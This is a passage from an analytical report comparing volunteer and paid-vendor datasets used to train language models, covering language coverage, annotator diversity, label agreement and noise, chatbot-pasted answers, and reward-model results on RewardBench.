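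Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that volunteers found such long requests unappealing. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it, and there are at least two other explanations. Real users often have a contract to summarise or an email to rewrite, but volunteers asked to invent a request have no such text at hand, so they naturally write a question. The guidelines also encouraged questions by asking for the sort that people put to search engines or specialists.

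The other explanation is OpenAssistant's rule about skipping. If more than 25 people declined to answer a message, the website halted the whole tree. This protected volunteers from nonsense, but it would also have removed requests that were merely long or dull. Kilcher and colleagues don't report how many trees ended this way, so the size of the effect is unknown. A vendor avoids this problem because it can pay people to do dull tasks, such as summarising a long document.

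The comparison of lengths is weak evidence of what paid workers would write if left to themselves. NVIDIA fixed the task categories in advance. The vendor, Scale AI, wrote about half of the 10,459 requests, and the rest came from templates. At least part of the difference between the two datasets comes from planning, which a volunteer project can also do.

The Dolly dataset contains about 15,000 requests and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks, who were paid, unlike volunteers, but had not been hired as labellers. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that Databricks instructed them to write examples in eight categories, including summarisation, classification, information extraction and closed question answering. Those are four of the five tasks on which OpenAssistant was weak. Evidently, people with no special background in labelling can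 write such examples when told to.

Volunteers might accept the same instructions, since OpenAssistant already steered people towards the tasks it needed. Kilcher and colleagues suggested giving volunteers a random Wikipedia page to write about, to broaden the topics. The page would also supply the document that a summarising task requires. Some people would probably leave, and OpenAssistant's records can't show how many.

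All of Dolly's examples are in English. The dataset also contains no comparisons between answers, so it can replace purchased instruction data but not preference data.

### Languages: wide but thin

Volunteers' clearest advantage is in languages. Singh and colleagues describe a year-long project by Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI company Cohere, to collect instruction data from fluent speakers. The project had 2,997 registered users in 119 countries. The finished dataset, Aya, has 204,114 request-and-answer pairs in 65 languages, and only 2% of it is in English.

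| | OpenAssistant | Aya | HelpSteer3, multilingual part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Volunteers | Volunteers | Managed by a vendor, Translated |
| Size | 161,443 messages | 204,114 pairs | 8,063 comparisons |
| Languages | 35 | 65 | 13 |
| Share in English | 43% | 2% | None |
| Largest language other than English | Spanish | Malagasy | Chinese |

HelpSteer3's 13 languages are all widely used: Chinese, Korean, French, Spanish, Japanese, German, Russian, Portuguese, Italian, Vietnamese, Dutch, Polish and Indonesian. Wang and colleagues chose requests roughly in proportion to how often each language appeared in a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. This makes sense for a company that wants to serve existing users, but a language with few users gets little data, which does nothing to make the assistant more attractive to people who speak that language.

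Aya's volunteers contributed more pairs in Malagasy, the language of Madagascar, than in any other language, with 14,597 in total. Researchers class 31 of the dataset's 65 languages as low-resource because so little digital text or labelled data exists for them. Wolof was not on the original list, but its speakers contributed so much that the organisers added it.

Aya shows that volunteers will work on languages in which nobody had commissioned data. A vendor might also have been able to hire Malagasy speakers, since NVIDIA's vendors recruited in dozens of countries. Singh and colleagues attribute the volunteers' willingness to community, identity and social justice. Telugu speakers, for example, made a point of adding as many poems as they could find in the traditional Sathakam form, which chatbots handled badly. Linåker and colleagues, who interviewed developers from 14 open language-model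 projects, also list wider language representation among the motives.

Aya's organisers also translated English data by machine, which is a cheaper way to cover many languages. The results show the value of native writing. One Dolly question asks which is a species of fish, "Bleak or Weary". In the Spanish machine translation, this became a question about whether the fish was discouraged or tired. Even a correct translation can carry over a question that makes little sense elsewhere, such as why American football is called football when players mostly use their hands. The organisers looked through 500 Dolly requests for ones that would work in many languages and kept 200.

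Volunteers' coverage is very uneven, however. The organisers aimed for 101 languages and required only 50 contributions to include one, but more than a third of the planned languages fell short. Kurdish qualified with 79 pairs. Half of the languages had 15 or fewer contributors. In 12 of them the five most active people wrote everything, and in Zulu and Sindhi a single person did.

Having few writers in a language affects the quality of the data as well as representation. Aya relied on peer review, in which contributors edited and rated one another's work in the same language. Sindhi had only one writer, so there was no peer to review the work and no way to catch errors by comparing contributors. One person's habit can also affect many examples. A contributor in English, Somali and Arabic submitted 3,684 pairs in which the "request" was a piece of text and the "answer" was its continuation.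 Models already continue text this way before instruction training, so these pairs teach nearly the opposite of what the project wanted.

HelpSteer3, by contrast, covers few languages, but several people judged each comparison, and their agreement after filtering (a weighted kappa of 0.86) was almost as high as in English. The vendor's dataset is the obvious choice for a developer who needs reliable preference data in Korean. A developer working in Malagasy or Wolof has to choose between volunteer data, machine translation and paying for a new collection.

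The Aya records also show how easily incentives steer unpaid work. Halfway through, the organisers added a quality score based on reviews by other contributors, and encouraged people to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. People then contributed more, and their answers got longer. Edited answers were an average of 25% longer than the originals. Some of this was surely an improvement, since an assistant learns very little from a one-word answer. But longer examples also received slightly better ratings (a correlation of 0.27), so contributors had a reason to pad their answers.

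Turnover was high, and the average contributor was active on five days of the year-long project. Conflict caused some of the losses. Civil war in Myanmar stopped the work of 35 motivated volunteers working on Burmese, and the Armenian coordinator left because of a conflict in Armenia. A vendor would face the same wars but could hire speakers who live abroad, while a volunteer project can only hope that they join.

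### People: balanced samples and similar answers

Aya covers many languages, but about 68% of its registered users were male, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35. They were a less skewed group than the respondents to OpenAssistant's survey, but still far from representative of the general population. Two projects that paid their participants chose them more carefully.

The first is PRISM, a University of Oxford project from 2024. Ziems and colleagues explain that it recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and sought out under-represented countries. It has 1,500 participants and 27,172 comparisons, with subsets that match the populations of the United States and the United Kingdom on age, gender and ethnicity. But only 1% of the comparisons are in a language other than English. Recruiting from more countries therefore does not necessarily add more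 languages, and Prolific's membership limits which countries a project can recruit from.

The second is Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) present in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. A labelling platform supplied 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, at $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. They made 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English. (Ziems and colleagues report 15,000 participants, but that figure is from a separate opinion survey that YouGov ran for the same paper.) Each country has a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, and these subsets include 2,215 people in total. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where opinions differ.

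A volunteer project cannot recruit to a quota, such as 200 Italian women over 60, but it can ask people about themselves when they sign up and then select a balanced subset. Aya collected age, gender and country at sign-up, and 28.5% of its users, about 850 people, identified as female. That would be plenty for a balanced subset of the whole project, but not for a language with only five writers. OpenAssistant's published figures on age and gender come only from its small survey, so its data cannot be balanced this way.

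Balanced recruitment is not enough, because people can only choose among the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular answers, the data cannot record the first group's preference.

To find out how common this is, the researchers used two scales from the World Values Survey, an international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival") to an emphasis on self-expression. In YouGov's survey, people in all five countries varied widely on both scales. The English answers of 21 leading models were almost all secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. In 60% to 80% of cases,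 a model's set of four answers included none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that leaned towards survival values.

To get more varied answers, Zhang and colleagues simply asked a single model to write four at once that represented "diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-values answer rose from 30% to 53%. They then used PRISM's requests to train models to favour one end of a scale. Models trained on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, beat the untrained ones about as often as chance would predict. Models trained on the varied answers won about 70% to 90% of the time. An AI judge made all the choices and also scored the results, so the experiment provides no evidence about PRISM's participants. It does show that a developer can waste the feedback of a well-chosen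 group of people by giving them near-identical answers to compare.

OpenAssistant might do better here because its volunteers wrote most of the answers themselves and weren't limited to what a model would say. But a young, mostly male group of technology enthusiasts could easily express the same narrow range of secular views. Zhang and colleagues left OpenAssistant out of their test because its annotators were unrepresentative, so the question remains open.

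Requests can be narrow in the same way as answers. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tag 5.6 million items from training and evaluation datasets for cultural content, such as local customs, food, festivals or values. For post-training data, they based the tags on the requests alone.

| Dataset | Source of the requests | Requests with cultural content |
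|---|---|---|
| Aya (original pairs only) | Volunteers in many countries | 68% |
| PRISM | Paid research participants | 50% |
| ShareLM | Real conversations with AI models | 24% |
| UltraFeedback | Existing prompt collections, with AI feedback | 18% |
| Dolci Instruct | Mixed sources, partly machine-written | 12% |

Adding more languages to a dataset increased the number of places it mentioned but soon stopped increasing the share of cultural content. Where the requests came from mattered more. This supports the view that people writing about their own lives add something that even a large set of translated or machine-written requests lacks.

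The ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages. The human annotators often disagreed about what counts as cultural. Corrected for chance, their agreement in English was 0.32, and the model's agreement with their majority was 0.27. Sahu and colleagues also work at the lab that organised Aya, and several of them helped create it. Still, noisy tags would not easily explain the gap between 68% and 12%.

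A likelier complication is that Aya's organisers encouraged contributors to write about their own language, literature, history and region, so the 68% reflects those instructions as well as the contributors themselves. That share is nearly three times the one in ShareLM's real conversations. A model trained only on Aya would get many examples about festivals and regional dishes and comparatively few of the debugging and document editing that people also want from an assistant. Aya is therefore more useful as a supplement to other instruction data than as a replacement for all of it.

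## Audits: errors, disagreement and machine-written answers in human labels

Paid labels contain mistakes, disagreements and text copied from chatbots, so volunteers don't have to be perfect to match them. It is harder to say how good volunteers have to be, because the published agreement figures for paid labels depend heavily on how much filtering was done before agreement was measured.

### Agreement before and after filtering

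The best-documented case is HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe how about 1,000 workers in the United States, managed by Scale AI, rated two answers to each of 10,681 requests. At least three people rated each answer on five qualities. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points on a five-point scale, two more people joined. The weighted kappa rose in two stages:

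| Quality | First collection | After improvements | After final filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

(The low figures for coherence are less alarming than they look. Nearly all the answers were coherent, and kappa tends to be low when one rating is much more common than the rest.)

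Several changes contributed to the first improvement. NVIDIA and Scale AI clarified the guidelines for awkward cases, such as whether a coherence rating should consider earlier turns of the conversation. At least two people reviewed every rating. Scale AI removed the ratings of workers it did not trust or who consistently disagreed with others, and the project kept only the three closest of up to five ratings per sample. In the final stage, the researchers dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which the remaining helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. In total, they and Scale AI discarded about half of all the ratings.

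Clearer guidelines can make people judge better, but most of the other steps raise agreement simply by removing disagreement. If five people chose between two answers by flipping coins, at least three would always agree, so a project that kept the three closest votes would report perfect agreement and a kappa of 1, although the labels contained no information. The effect is weaker with a longer scale or fewer raters, but it always raises measured agreement. The HelpSteer2 figures don't separate this effect from the benefit of better guidelines.

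A companion dataset comes closer to separating them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports on Scale AI workers who compared the two answers directly, on the scale from −3 to +3 that HelpSteer3 later used. The raw kappa was 0.489. Keeping the three closest judgements per task and dropping the 10% of tasks with the widest remaining spread raised it to 0.843. Dropping the 22% of tasks whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. The increase came entirely from discarding judgements and tasks, not from better instructions or workers changing their minds.

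Suppose five workers give the ratings −3, −3, 2, 2 and 3. The three closest ratings are 2, 2 and 3, so the item enters the dataset as a clear preference for the second answer. The record no longer shows that two of the five workers thought the first answer was much better. They may have been careless, or may have noticed an error that the others missed.

HelpSteer3's kappa of 0.890 comes from nearly the same procedure. A better comparison for volunteers' raw agreement is about 0.47 to 0.49, which Scale AI's workers reached before anyone removed their disagreements.

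A volunteer project can also filter labels if it collects several for each item. OpenAssistant's published settings called for three rankings of every set of answers, so it could have dropped the sets on which people disagreed. A buyer who discards half the labels pays twice as much for each one that remains. For a volunteer project, discarding labels means using more of volunteers' time for each label kept, and some volunteers might leave if they find out that their work was discarded.

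Better instructions can also raise agreement without discarding any data. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset about harmful and harmless answers, employed 70 full-time crowdworkers, who often disagreed with the researchers about what counted as a harmless answer to a harmful request. They also disagreed about how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control. The researchers blamed their own overly simple criteria. After they redefined the categories, agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%. Volunteers could have followed the new definitions just as easily, but the researchers also discussed problems with the workers almost daily, which is harder with thousands of people who each contribute for ten minutes.

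### Whether the vendor leaves a mark

Scale AI and Translated supplied the ratings for HelpSteer3. Scale AI's workers most often called one answer "better", while Translated's ratings clustered around a tie. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its workers, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements. Another explanation they offer is that the multilingual requests were easier and so produced answers of more equal quality.

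The two datasets together allow a rough check. The requests came mostly from ShareGPT and WildChat, two collections of real conversations with ChatGPT.

| Data | Vendor | Main source of requests | Most common judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, general and science | Scale AI | WildChat | One answer is better |
| HelpSteer3, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | One answer is better |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | Near a tie |
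| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near a tie |

Neither explanation is sufficient alone. Ratings from Scale AI's workers clustered near a tie in the earlier dataset, so the company does not always produce strong judgements. The code requests came from the same source as the multilingual ones and still produced strong judgements. Scale AI may have changed its training between the two projects, or answers to coding requests may differ more in quality. A vendor effect is plausible, but testing for one would require an experiment in which two vendors label the same items.

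### How noisy is Anthropic's crowdworker data?

Anthropic checked its workers much less closely when it collected HH-RLHF. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), it recruited people on Mechanical Turk and Upwork to chat with a model and choose between two answers at each turn. The researchers spot-checked the workers' writing rather than filtering workers by the quality of their labels, because they expected people who wrote well and had interesting conversations to judge answers well too.

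When Bai and colleagues later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers', they agreed only about 63% of the time. The crowdworkers often preferred answers containing broken web links, which they could have discovered by clicking. The researchers had checked the work lightly, hoping that diversity and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for it. But only the worker holding each conversation chose the answer, so no vote averaged out mistakes. The crowd was also small, with about 20 people having produced roughly 80% of the data when the researchers first looked for their most prolific workers.

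The highest estimate of the dataset's noise is 39%, from Pan and colleagues, who used a program called Cleanlab. In the usual procedure, a model is trained on part of the data and predicts the labels of the rest, and Cleanlab flags labels that contradict the model's confident predictions. Nobody has to check the flagged labels, so the method measures how predictable the labels are, which is only an indirect sign of whether they are correct.

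The estimates for other datasets show why the difference matters. UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4, has an estimated noise rate of 6%. A model's judgements are consistent, so another model can learn to predict them, including their systematic biases. The estimate for the first HelpSteer dataset is even lower, at 3.6%, although only one person rated each answer. Scale AI's workers started with a kappa of 0.465 on its successor, so it is very hard to believe that fewer than 4% of the earlier ratings were wrong. SHP, a dataset built from Reddit users' votes on posts, has the highest estimate, at 48%. These votes may just be hard to predict, since an actual error rate of 48% would make them practically worthless.

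The 39% may also include labels that are wrong even though the crowdworker chose correctly. Pan and colleagues score one answer at a time, and they count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, about twice the 162,000 comparisons that Bai and colleagues describe. They appear to have split each pair and labelled the chosen answer good and the rejected one bad. If so, whenever both answers are good, the rejected one gets a false label. For example, if a crowdworker chose the better of two decent recipes for lentil soup, the other would be labelled bad, and the program would be correct to flag that label.

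In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the models' scores for both answers in each pair. In about 25% of pairs, the answer with the higher average was the one the crowdworker had rejected. The models were trained on the labels they were used to check, so they may have absorbed some of the mistakes. They also shared all their training data, so they provide far fewer than ten independent judgements.

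As a check, the researchers asked GPT-4 to label a separate set of pairs. It agreed with the crowdworkers on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the reward models most strongly supported the human label, and on only 16.4% of the 500 where they most strongly opposed it. On pairs with scores near zero, agreement was 54.4%, close to chance. In one such pair, it makes no sense to call either choice a mistake. The user had asked for help with a running routine, and the first answer asked what kind of running they were interested in, while the second asked what kind of program they were looking for.

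The 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers gives another rough estimate of the crowdworkers' error rate, which would be 37% if the researchers were always right. But researchers also make mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier summarising project in which researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. If Anthropic's researchers were equally consistent and everyone's errors were independent, each researcher was right about 84% of the time. The estimate for crowdworkers then falls to 31%, because 0.84 × 0.69 + 0.16 × 0.31 is about 0.63.

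| Basis of the estimate | Share of HH-RLHF labels that look wrong |
|---|---|
| Cleanlab | 39% |
| Disagreement with researchers who are always right | 37% |
| Disagreement with researchers who are right 84% of the time | 31% |
| Average score of ten reward models | 25% |

All four rows assume that each label has a right answer, so they count honest differences of opinion as errors. HH-RLHF probably has many such differences. Shen and colleagues found that its paired answers resemble each other much more closely than UltraFeedback's do. They also found signs of more noise in the labels themselves, since reward models trained on HH-RLHF lost confidence faster than most when the researchers added random errors. A fair reading is that somewhere between a quarter and two-fifths of the labels would go the other way under a different judge, and that some unknown part of these are real mistakes.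 (Chatbots are not to blame, because Anthropic published the dataset months before ChatGPT came out.)

### Correct choices between bad answers

A label can be correct and still teach the wrong thing. About a quarter of HH-RLHF consists of conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and then marked the more harmful of two. Anthropic treated the other one as the preferred answer. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of these preferred answers and sorted them into three groups:

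- 11.8% were acceptable, because the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful.
- 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed, for example by repeating the question or printing a string of symbols.
- 43.7% were harmful, and had won because the alternative was worse.

Chehbouni and colleagues did not dispute the crowdworkers' choices. Better labellers would have produced much the same dataset, because the model of the time often gave them no good answer to choose. Anthropic had also left "harmful" undefined to get a variety of requests, and some workers interpreted it very loosely. One tried to provoke the model by asking what it would write with alphabet soup.

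Volunteers who rank a model's answers would run into the same problem, though OpenAssistant's volunteers could at least write a better answer themselves. HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3 more simply let workers say that neither answer was valid.

### Why labellers disagree

To find out how much disagreement comes from carelessness, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets. One was HelpSteer2, including the items that NVIDIA had filtered out. The other was MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts compared each pair of answers. Labellers clearly differed over which answer was better on 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs. The weighted kappas were 0.389 and 0.268. (The HelpSteer2 figure is lower than the 0.465 in the table above partly because Zhang and colleagues subtracted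 one helpfulness score from the other to get a preference.)

They then read samples of these disagreements and looked for the causes. A pair could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
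| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The remaining causes mostly involved refusals. One MultiPref request was for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer was that there were none, the other listed some, and people disagreed about which was better.

Over 75% of the disagreements involved style, technical level or an ambiguous request. For example, one person wants a 53-word answer on whether to give a gold or a silver necklace, and another wants 356 words. Neither has made a mistake, so a project that treats one of these preferences as noise is choosing a house style. The last row of the table covers pairs in which an answer contained an error that some people missed or considered less important, so even that row doesn't measure careless labelling directly.

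These percentages come from small samples. The researchers read 100 disagreements from each dataset to draw up their list of causes, then three of them labelled 50 more from each. Their kappa was just under 0.6, so they did not always agree on the causes. The gap between style and error is still large enough that a good deal of imprecision would not close it.

This evidence favours volunteers in one respect. If most disagreement reflects taste, closer supervision will do little to improve the judgements, although it can teach everyone to apply the same taste. The choice of volunteers then matters more, because a few hundred young programmers may agree on a format that other people dislike.

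To find errors in an answer, someone has to look up a claim, run the code or click the link. HelpSteer3's guidelines encouraged workers to check facts with a search engine, and its vendor could pay them for the extra time. OpenAssistant's guidelines also put accuracy first, but the project relied on volunteers to check without pay.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same items

MultiPref makes it possible to test whether expert labels differ from crudworkers' labels, because both groups judged the same 10,461 pairs. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, made this comparison and found that the two experts on an item disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, so the "expert majority" often depends on how ties are broken. Depending on the tie-breaking rule, experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of items.

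Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. Experts and crowdworkers gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these items, counting ties, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

Chance could produce the 9.2% that Jha observed without any difference in skill or values between experts and crowdworkers. If all four people come from a single group and each picks the more popular answer 80% of the time, any two of them agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Both pairs agree internally with probability 0.68² = 0.462, and they agree on opposite answers with probability 2 × 0.8² × 0.2² = 0.051. So when both pairs agree internally, they choose opposite answers about 11% of the time, slightly more than Jha observed. This calculation leaves out ties and treats all items as equally difficult, so it is only a rough benchmark.

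In Jha's second dataset, the creators of MT-Bench, a test for chatbots, and experts they recruited had judged some of the same answers. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Both groups were well qualified, yet they contradicted each other about as often as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers did.

The choice of group also did not change the ranking of the six models in each dataset. Jha warns against relying much on this result, because one pair of models was close enough to have had a 38% chance of swapping places. With ten models spread over the same range, the chance of at least one change in the ranking would be about 86%.

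MultiPref provides little evidence that screened experts give better preference labels than crowdworkers on general requests. It also provides no evidence that the two groups are equally good, because nobody established which answers were better. A group that checked every fact and a group that guessed could have produced the same statistics. The result also shouldn't be extended to specialist science or code, where knowledge matters more than taste.

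One crowdworker's rating can be a poor guide to how other crowdworkers would rate the same answer. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had 468 people recruited through Prolific rate 900 answers from AI assistants, with about five ratings per answer. Agreement between one person and the average of the others was 0.320 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, while agreement between OpenAI's o3 model and the human average was 0.583. When the researchers inspected cases where o3 and the crowd differed, they tended to side with o3. They weren't neutral, because they were testing a benchmark that used o3 as its judge, but the low agreement among people doesn't depend on their opinion. A project that collects one label per item records a good deal of individual variation, whether or not it pays for the labels.

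### Answers pasted from chatbots

Since late 2022, workers paid by the task have been able to get fluent answers from a chatbot in seconds. Veselovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. They recorded keystrokes and trained a program to recognise machine-written summaries, and estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries.

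A follow-up study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), gave a similar summarising task to 168 people on Prolific that July and estimated the prevalence of language model use at 33% to 35%. Only 53% of the Prolific workers had copied and pasted text, compared with 89% on Mechanical Turk, so pasting is a warning sign but not proof. Participants in the follow-up were neither told to use chatbots nor told to avoid them, and chatbots are particularly useful for summarising.

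Xu and Malkin (2026) report the newest measurements in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, from a five-minute survey about drones and privacy that ran in July and August 2025 and paid $1.25. Based on pasting, switching between browser tabs, typing patterns and the answers themselves, they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% of those on Mechanical Turk of using a chatbot for at least one written answer.

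The groups had only about 50 people each, and Xu and Malkin had no way to confirm their suspicions, so the Prolific figure could easily be off by a factor of two. But the difference between the two platforms is much too large to be due to chance. Concluding that Prolific improved between 2023 and 2025 is risky, because giving an opinion about drones is a very different task from summarising a medical paper.

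Attempts to prevent AI use had mixed results. Xu and Malkin found no suspected cases among 50 Prolific participants whom they asked not to use AI, but cases were rare to begin with, so this may have been luck. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced chatbot use but also made the data worse. Removing the easiest shortcut does not necessarily lead people who want to spend as little effort as possible to write thoughtful answers.

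Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, and 44 had noticed machine-written ones. The most common clues were a chatbot-like style and suspiciously fast work. Only five of the 44 had used detection software. Most excluded the suspect answers, but 13.6% kept them without treating them differently. Nine of the 155 people who answered the survey admitted to using AI to fill in parts of it.

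When annotators paste chatbot answers into instruction data, the buyer pays human rates for AI feedback, and a dataset described as human-written is partly machine-written. Preference data may suffer just as much, but the damage is harder to detect because an annotator who asks a chatbot which answer is better records only a choice. HelpSteer3 required a short written reason for each preference, which at least gives reviewers something to inspect. It also banned AI tools, and both vendors took steps to enforce the ban.

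Volunteers have less reason to cheat than paid workers, since they earn nothing and can leave at any time. But OpenAssistant had points and leaderboards, so a competitive volunteer could gain from pasting in machine-written answers. Some volunteers may also have thought that a polished ChatGPT answer was a helpful contribution. Rates of machine-written answers on Mechanical Turk, and even on Prolific, are a poor guide to the rate among volunteers because participants on both platforms work for money.

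### Testing volunteers against paid workers

None of these audits gave volunteers and vendor workers the same items. OpenAssistant and the paid datasets differ in their requests, answers, instructions and filtering as well as in who did the work, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of pay.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. Suppose vendor workers match a careful expert answer key 80% of the time and volunteers match it 75% of the time. A study would need about 1,100 labels from each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At one to ten dollars per label, the vendor labels would cost $1,100 to $11,000. The answer key would probably cost more, because experts would have to check facts and run code.

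The answer key should cover only items with a defensible right answer. For matters of taste, it is better to measure how closely each group's split of opinion matches that of the people who will use the assistant. Both groups should see the same guidelines, and the researchers should publish the full, unfiltered set of labels. Otherwise the vendor's workers would again get credit for agreement that came from removing dissenters afterwards.

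## Training experiments: the same model on different feedback data

Better labels matter only if they produce a better model, so the fairest way to compare volunteer data with bought data is to train copies of one base model, changing only the feedback, and test them against each other. NVIDIA ran an experiment close to this in 2024.

### Four datasets and one base model

Wang and colleagues, who had just built HelpSteer2, trained four reward models from Meta's Llama 3 70B, each on a different set of human feedback. They scored them on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 requests that each come with a better and a worse answer. A reward model gets an item right if it gives the better answer the higher score, so guessing would earn 50%. There are four categories:

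- Chat pairs a good answer with a bad one.
- Chat-Hard pairs a great answer with a merely good one.
- Safety pairs a refusal with an answer that complies with an unsafe request.
- Reasoning pairs correct and incorrect answers in maths and code.

The overall score is the average of the four.

| Training data | Labellers | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
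| HelpSteer2 | Vendor, at least three per answer | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 88.8 |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 | 79.1 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, one per comparison | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 | 73.9 |
| HelpSteer | Vendor, one per answer | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 66.1 |

The model scored almost 10 points lower when trained on the volunteers' data than when trained on one vendor dataset, but 13 points higher than when trained on another. Scale AI managed the labellers for both vendor datasets, so pay alone cannot explain the ranking.

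Almost all of the overall gap between OpenAssistant and HelpSteer2 comes from Chat-Hard and Safety. OpenAssistant tied with HelpSteer2 on Chat and came within a point of it on Reasoning. Its lead over the first HelpSteer comes entirely from Safety and Reasoning. On Chat-Hard, those two datasets scored 59.2 and 59.7, not much better than guessing. Wang and colleagues consider this category the most relevant for developers trying to improve an already decent assistant. In it, the volunteers' data did about as well as data from paid labellers who each worked alone, and far worse than data from paid labellers who checked one another.

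Meta's assistant, Llama 3 70B Instruct, scored 76.0 when it simply judged the same items. Training on the volunteers' data produced a slightly higher score, while training on HH-RLHF or the first HelpSteer produced lower scores.

RewardBench also has an optional fifth category, made up of test items from older human preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, which NVIDIA left out of the totals. The scores in this category were close. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 66.5, compared with 66.7 for OpenAssistant, 67.7 for the first HelpSteer and 68.8 for HH-RLHF. NVIDIA had good reasons to exclude these items, since they favour models trained on the matching datasets and probably contain many wrong labels. But OpenAssistant is not one of the source datasets, so it matched HelpSteer2 without that advantage. HelpSteer2 improves results on carefully built test items, but not on predicting what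 earlier crowds chose.

### What else differed

Dataset size cannot explain the result, because the smallest dataset, HelpSteer2, performed best. It has 10,681 pairs of answers, while HH-RLHF has more than 160,000. Shen and colleagues found much the same with smaller models. More data from the same source often failed to improve RewardBench scores and sometimes lowered them, and training on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

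Tuning favoured HelpSteer2. NVIDIA searched for the best learning rate for the HelpSteer2 model, then reused the same settings for the other three datasets. That model also produces five separate scores, for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, and the researchers combined them using the weights that worked best on RewardBench itself. Tuning the weights on the test probably mattered little. When Wang and colleagues later trained a newer Llama model on the helpfulness ratings alone, which required no weighting, it scored 93.0, compared with 92.4 for a version with all five scores.

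The same later experiment also tested the format of the feedback. OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF contain rankings or choices between answers, whereas HelpSteer2 contains ratings. HelpSteer2-Preference adds direct comparisons of the same answers, which isolates the effect of format. On RewardBench, the best model trained on ratings scored 93.0, and the best one trained from scratch on comparisons scored 92.7, or 91.5 when training ignored how strongly people preferred an answer. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that most training methods still use strength of preference crudely, and proposes learning from the data how far apart "slightly better" and "much better" are. Even so, the choice of format seems to change the RewardBench score by only a point or two.

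Written reasons were even less useful for training. Models that learned to reproduce the labellers' explanations before giving a verdict scored 88.1, while similar models that learned only the verdict scored 90.0. A volunteer project might still want to collect reasons to check for careless or machine-made judgements, but it does not need them for training.

That leaves two large differences whose effects the experiment cannot separate: the number of labellers per answer, and the age and quality of the answers. The first HelpSteer used answers from a single NVIDIA model, and they averaged 497 characters. HelpSteer2's answers came mostly from several newer models and averaged 1,493 characters. Nearly all of HelpSteer2's answers were coherent, so its labellers spent their time telling good answers from very good ones, which is what Chat-Hard tests. OpenAssistant's volunteers had mostly ranked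 short answers by other volunteers. If they had ranked HelpSteer2's answers instead, they might have produced a much better reward model with no more skill or effort.

The effect of who labels the data would be easy to test, because HelpSteer2's requests and answers are public. Collecting three volunteer ratings for each of its 21,362 answers would take about 64,000 tasks, a tenth of the number OpenAssistant's volunteers completed. Training one reward model on these ratings and another on the vendor's would then isolate that effect.

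### Flaws in RewardBench

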